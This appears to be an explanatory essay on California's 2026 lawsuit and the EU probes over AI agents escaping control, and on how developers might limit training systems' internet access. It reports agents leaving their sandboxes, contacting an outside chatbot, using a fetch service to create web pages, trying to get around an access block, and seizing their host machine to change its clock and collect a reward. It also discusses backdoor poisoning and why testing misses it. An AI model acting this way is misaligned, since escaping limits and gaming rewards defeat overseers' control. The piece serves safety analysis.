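On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face break-in the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

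In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000, although it might count them differently. California also wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices, which could matter much more than the penalties. One allegation especially relevant to that order is that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these claims yet.

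In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The European Commission was planning formal proceedings for December or January, though officially it had only asked both companies for information. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The research exemption may therefore not protect a developer who connects an unreleased system to the internet.

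### The case for open access

Open internet access lets a system learn current slang, or what people have started to find rude about smart glasses. It also makes tests more realistic. AISI gave its models internet access because real attackers have it. A model that will encounter hostile pages after release should encounter some beforehand, while its developers are monitoring it.

Restricting internet access can also cause problems. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required online files, but had blocked the agent's access to them. The agent spent a long time on the impossible task and tried to get around the block. Developers who block internet access also have to remove the tasks that require it.

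AISI still allows internet access in hacking tests because it makes them more realistic, but its staff must now justify each use. Realism is a much weaker reason for giving a system internet access to learn social norms. The system can learn as much from a saved copy of a forum argument about wedding presents as from the live page, and there is no need to test whether it can log in to the forum.

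### Middle courses and what they cost

A system that learns from a dated snapshot won't know about recent changes. Most everyday norms change over years, so a copy that is six months old should miss little about queues or funerals, but it will miss more about new technology and current events. The delay also gives moderators time to remove vandalism and planted text. For example, a developer could take only those versions of a wiki page that have survived for a month.

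Filtering by source removes more useful text. Newspapers and encyclopedias have editors, but the frankest writing about manners is in forums, reviews and advice threads, where anyone can post. If developers remove these, the model loses many of the apologies and complaints from which it could learn unwritten rules. A better compromise is to keep such sites but limit how much any one account or group of near-identical pages contributes. This would have helped against Tay's attackers, though probably not against 250 varied documents.

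Limiting an AI to read-only access to live pages takes away almost nothing it could learn from the open web. It does exclude groups that require an account, where people may write more freely, but those people have the best reason to object to a machine reading their posts. Read-only access is hard to enforce. In May, OpenAI's agents used a service meant for fetching web content to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI now restricts high-risk work to a store of saved pages and permits live fetching for other research only case by case. It has also added separate controls that the models should not be able to change. The company said its first emergency measures came "at the cost of research velocity".

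Developers can also test each update before they adopt it, which costs time and computing power. Suppose that an update makes a model behave badly in a share p of situations. The chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss the problem is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears once in a thousand situations, a thousand tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Even 3,000 tests are very unlikely to find a backdoor, because a tester would have to type the trigger phrase by chance. Testing is therefore good at catching an update that has made the model generally ruder but poor at catching deliberate poisoning, so it cannot replace control over the training data. The test questions also have to stay off the internet.

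These measures work well together. Developers can train the model on filtered snapshots, let it consult live pages through a read-only service, and test every new version. The system then has less access to recent knowledge and private conversation, and it can't learn by posting.

They could recover part of that last loss with a private copy of a social network, where volunteers who know they are dealing with an AI reply to its posts. The copy would still need containment. In one OpenAI training exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received its reward.
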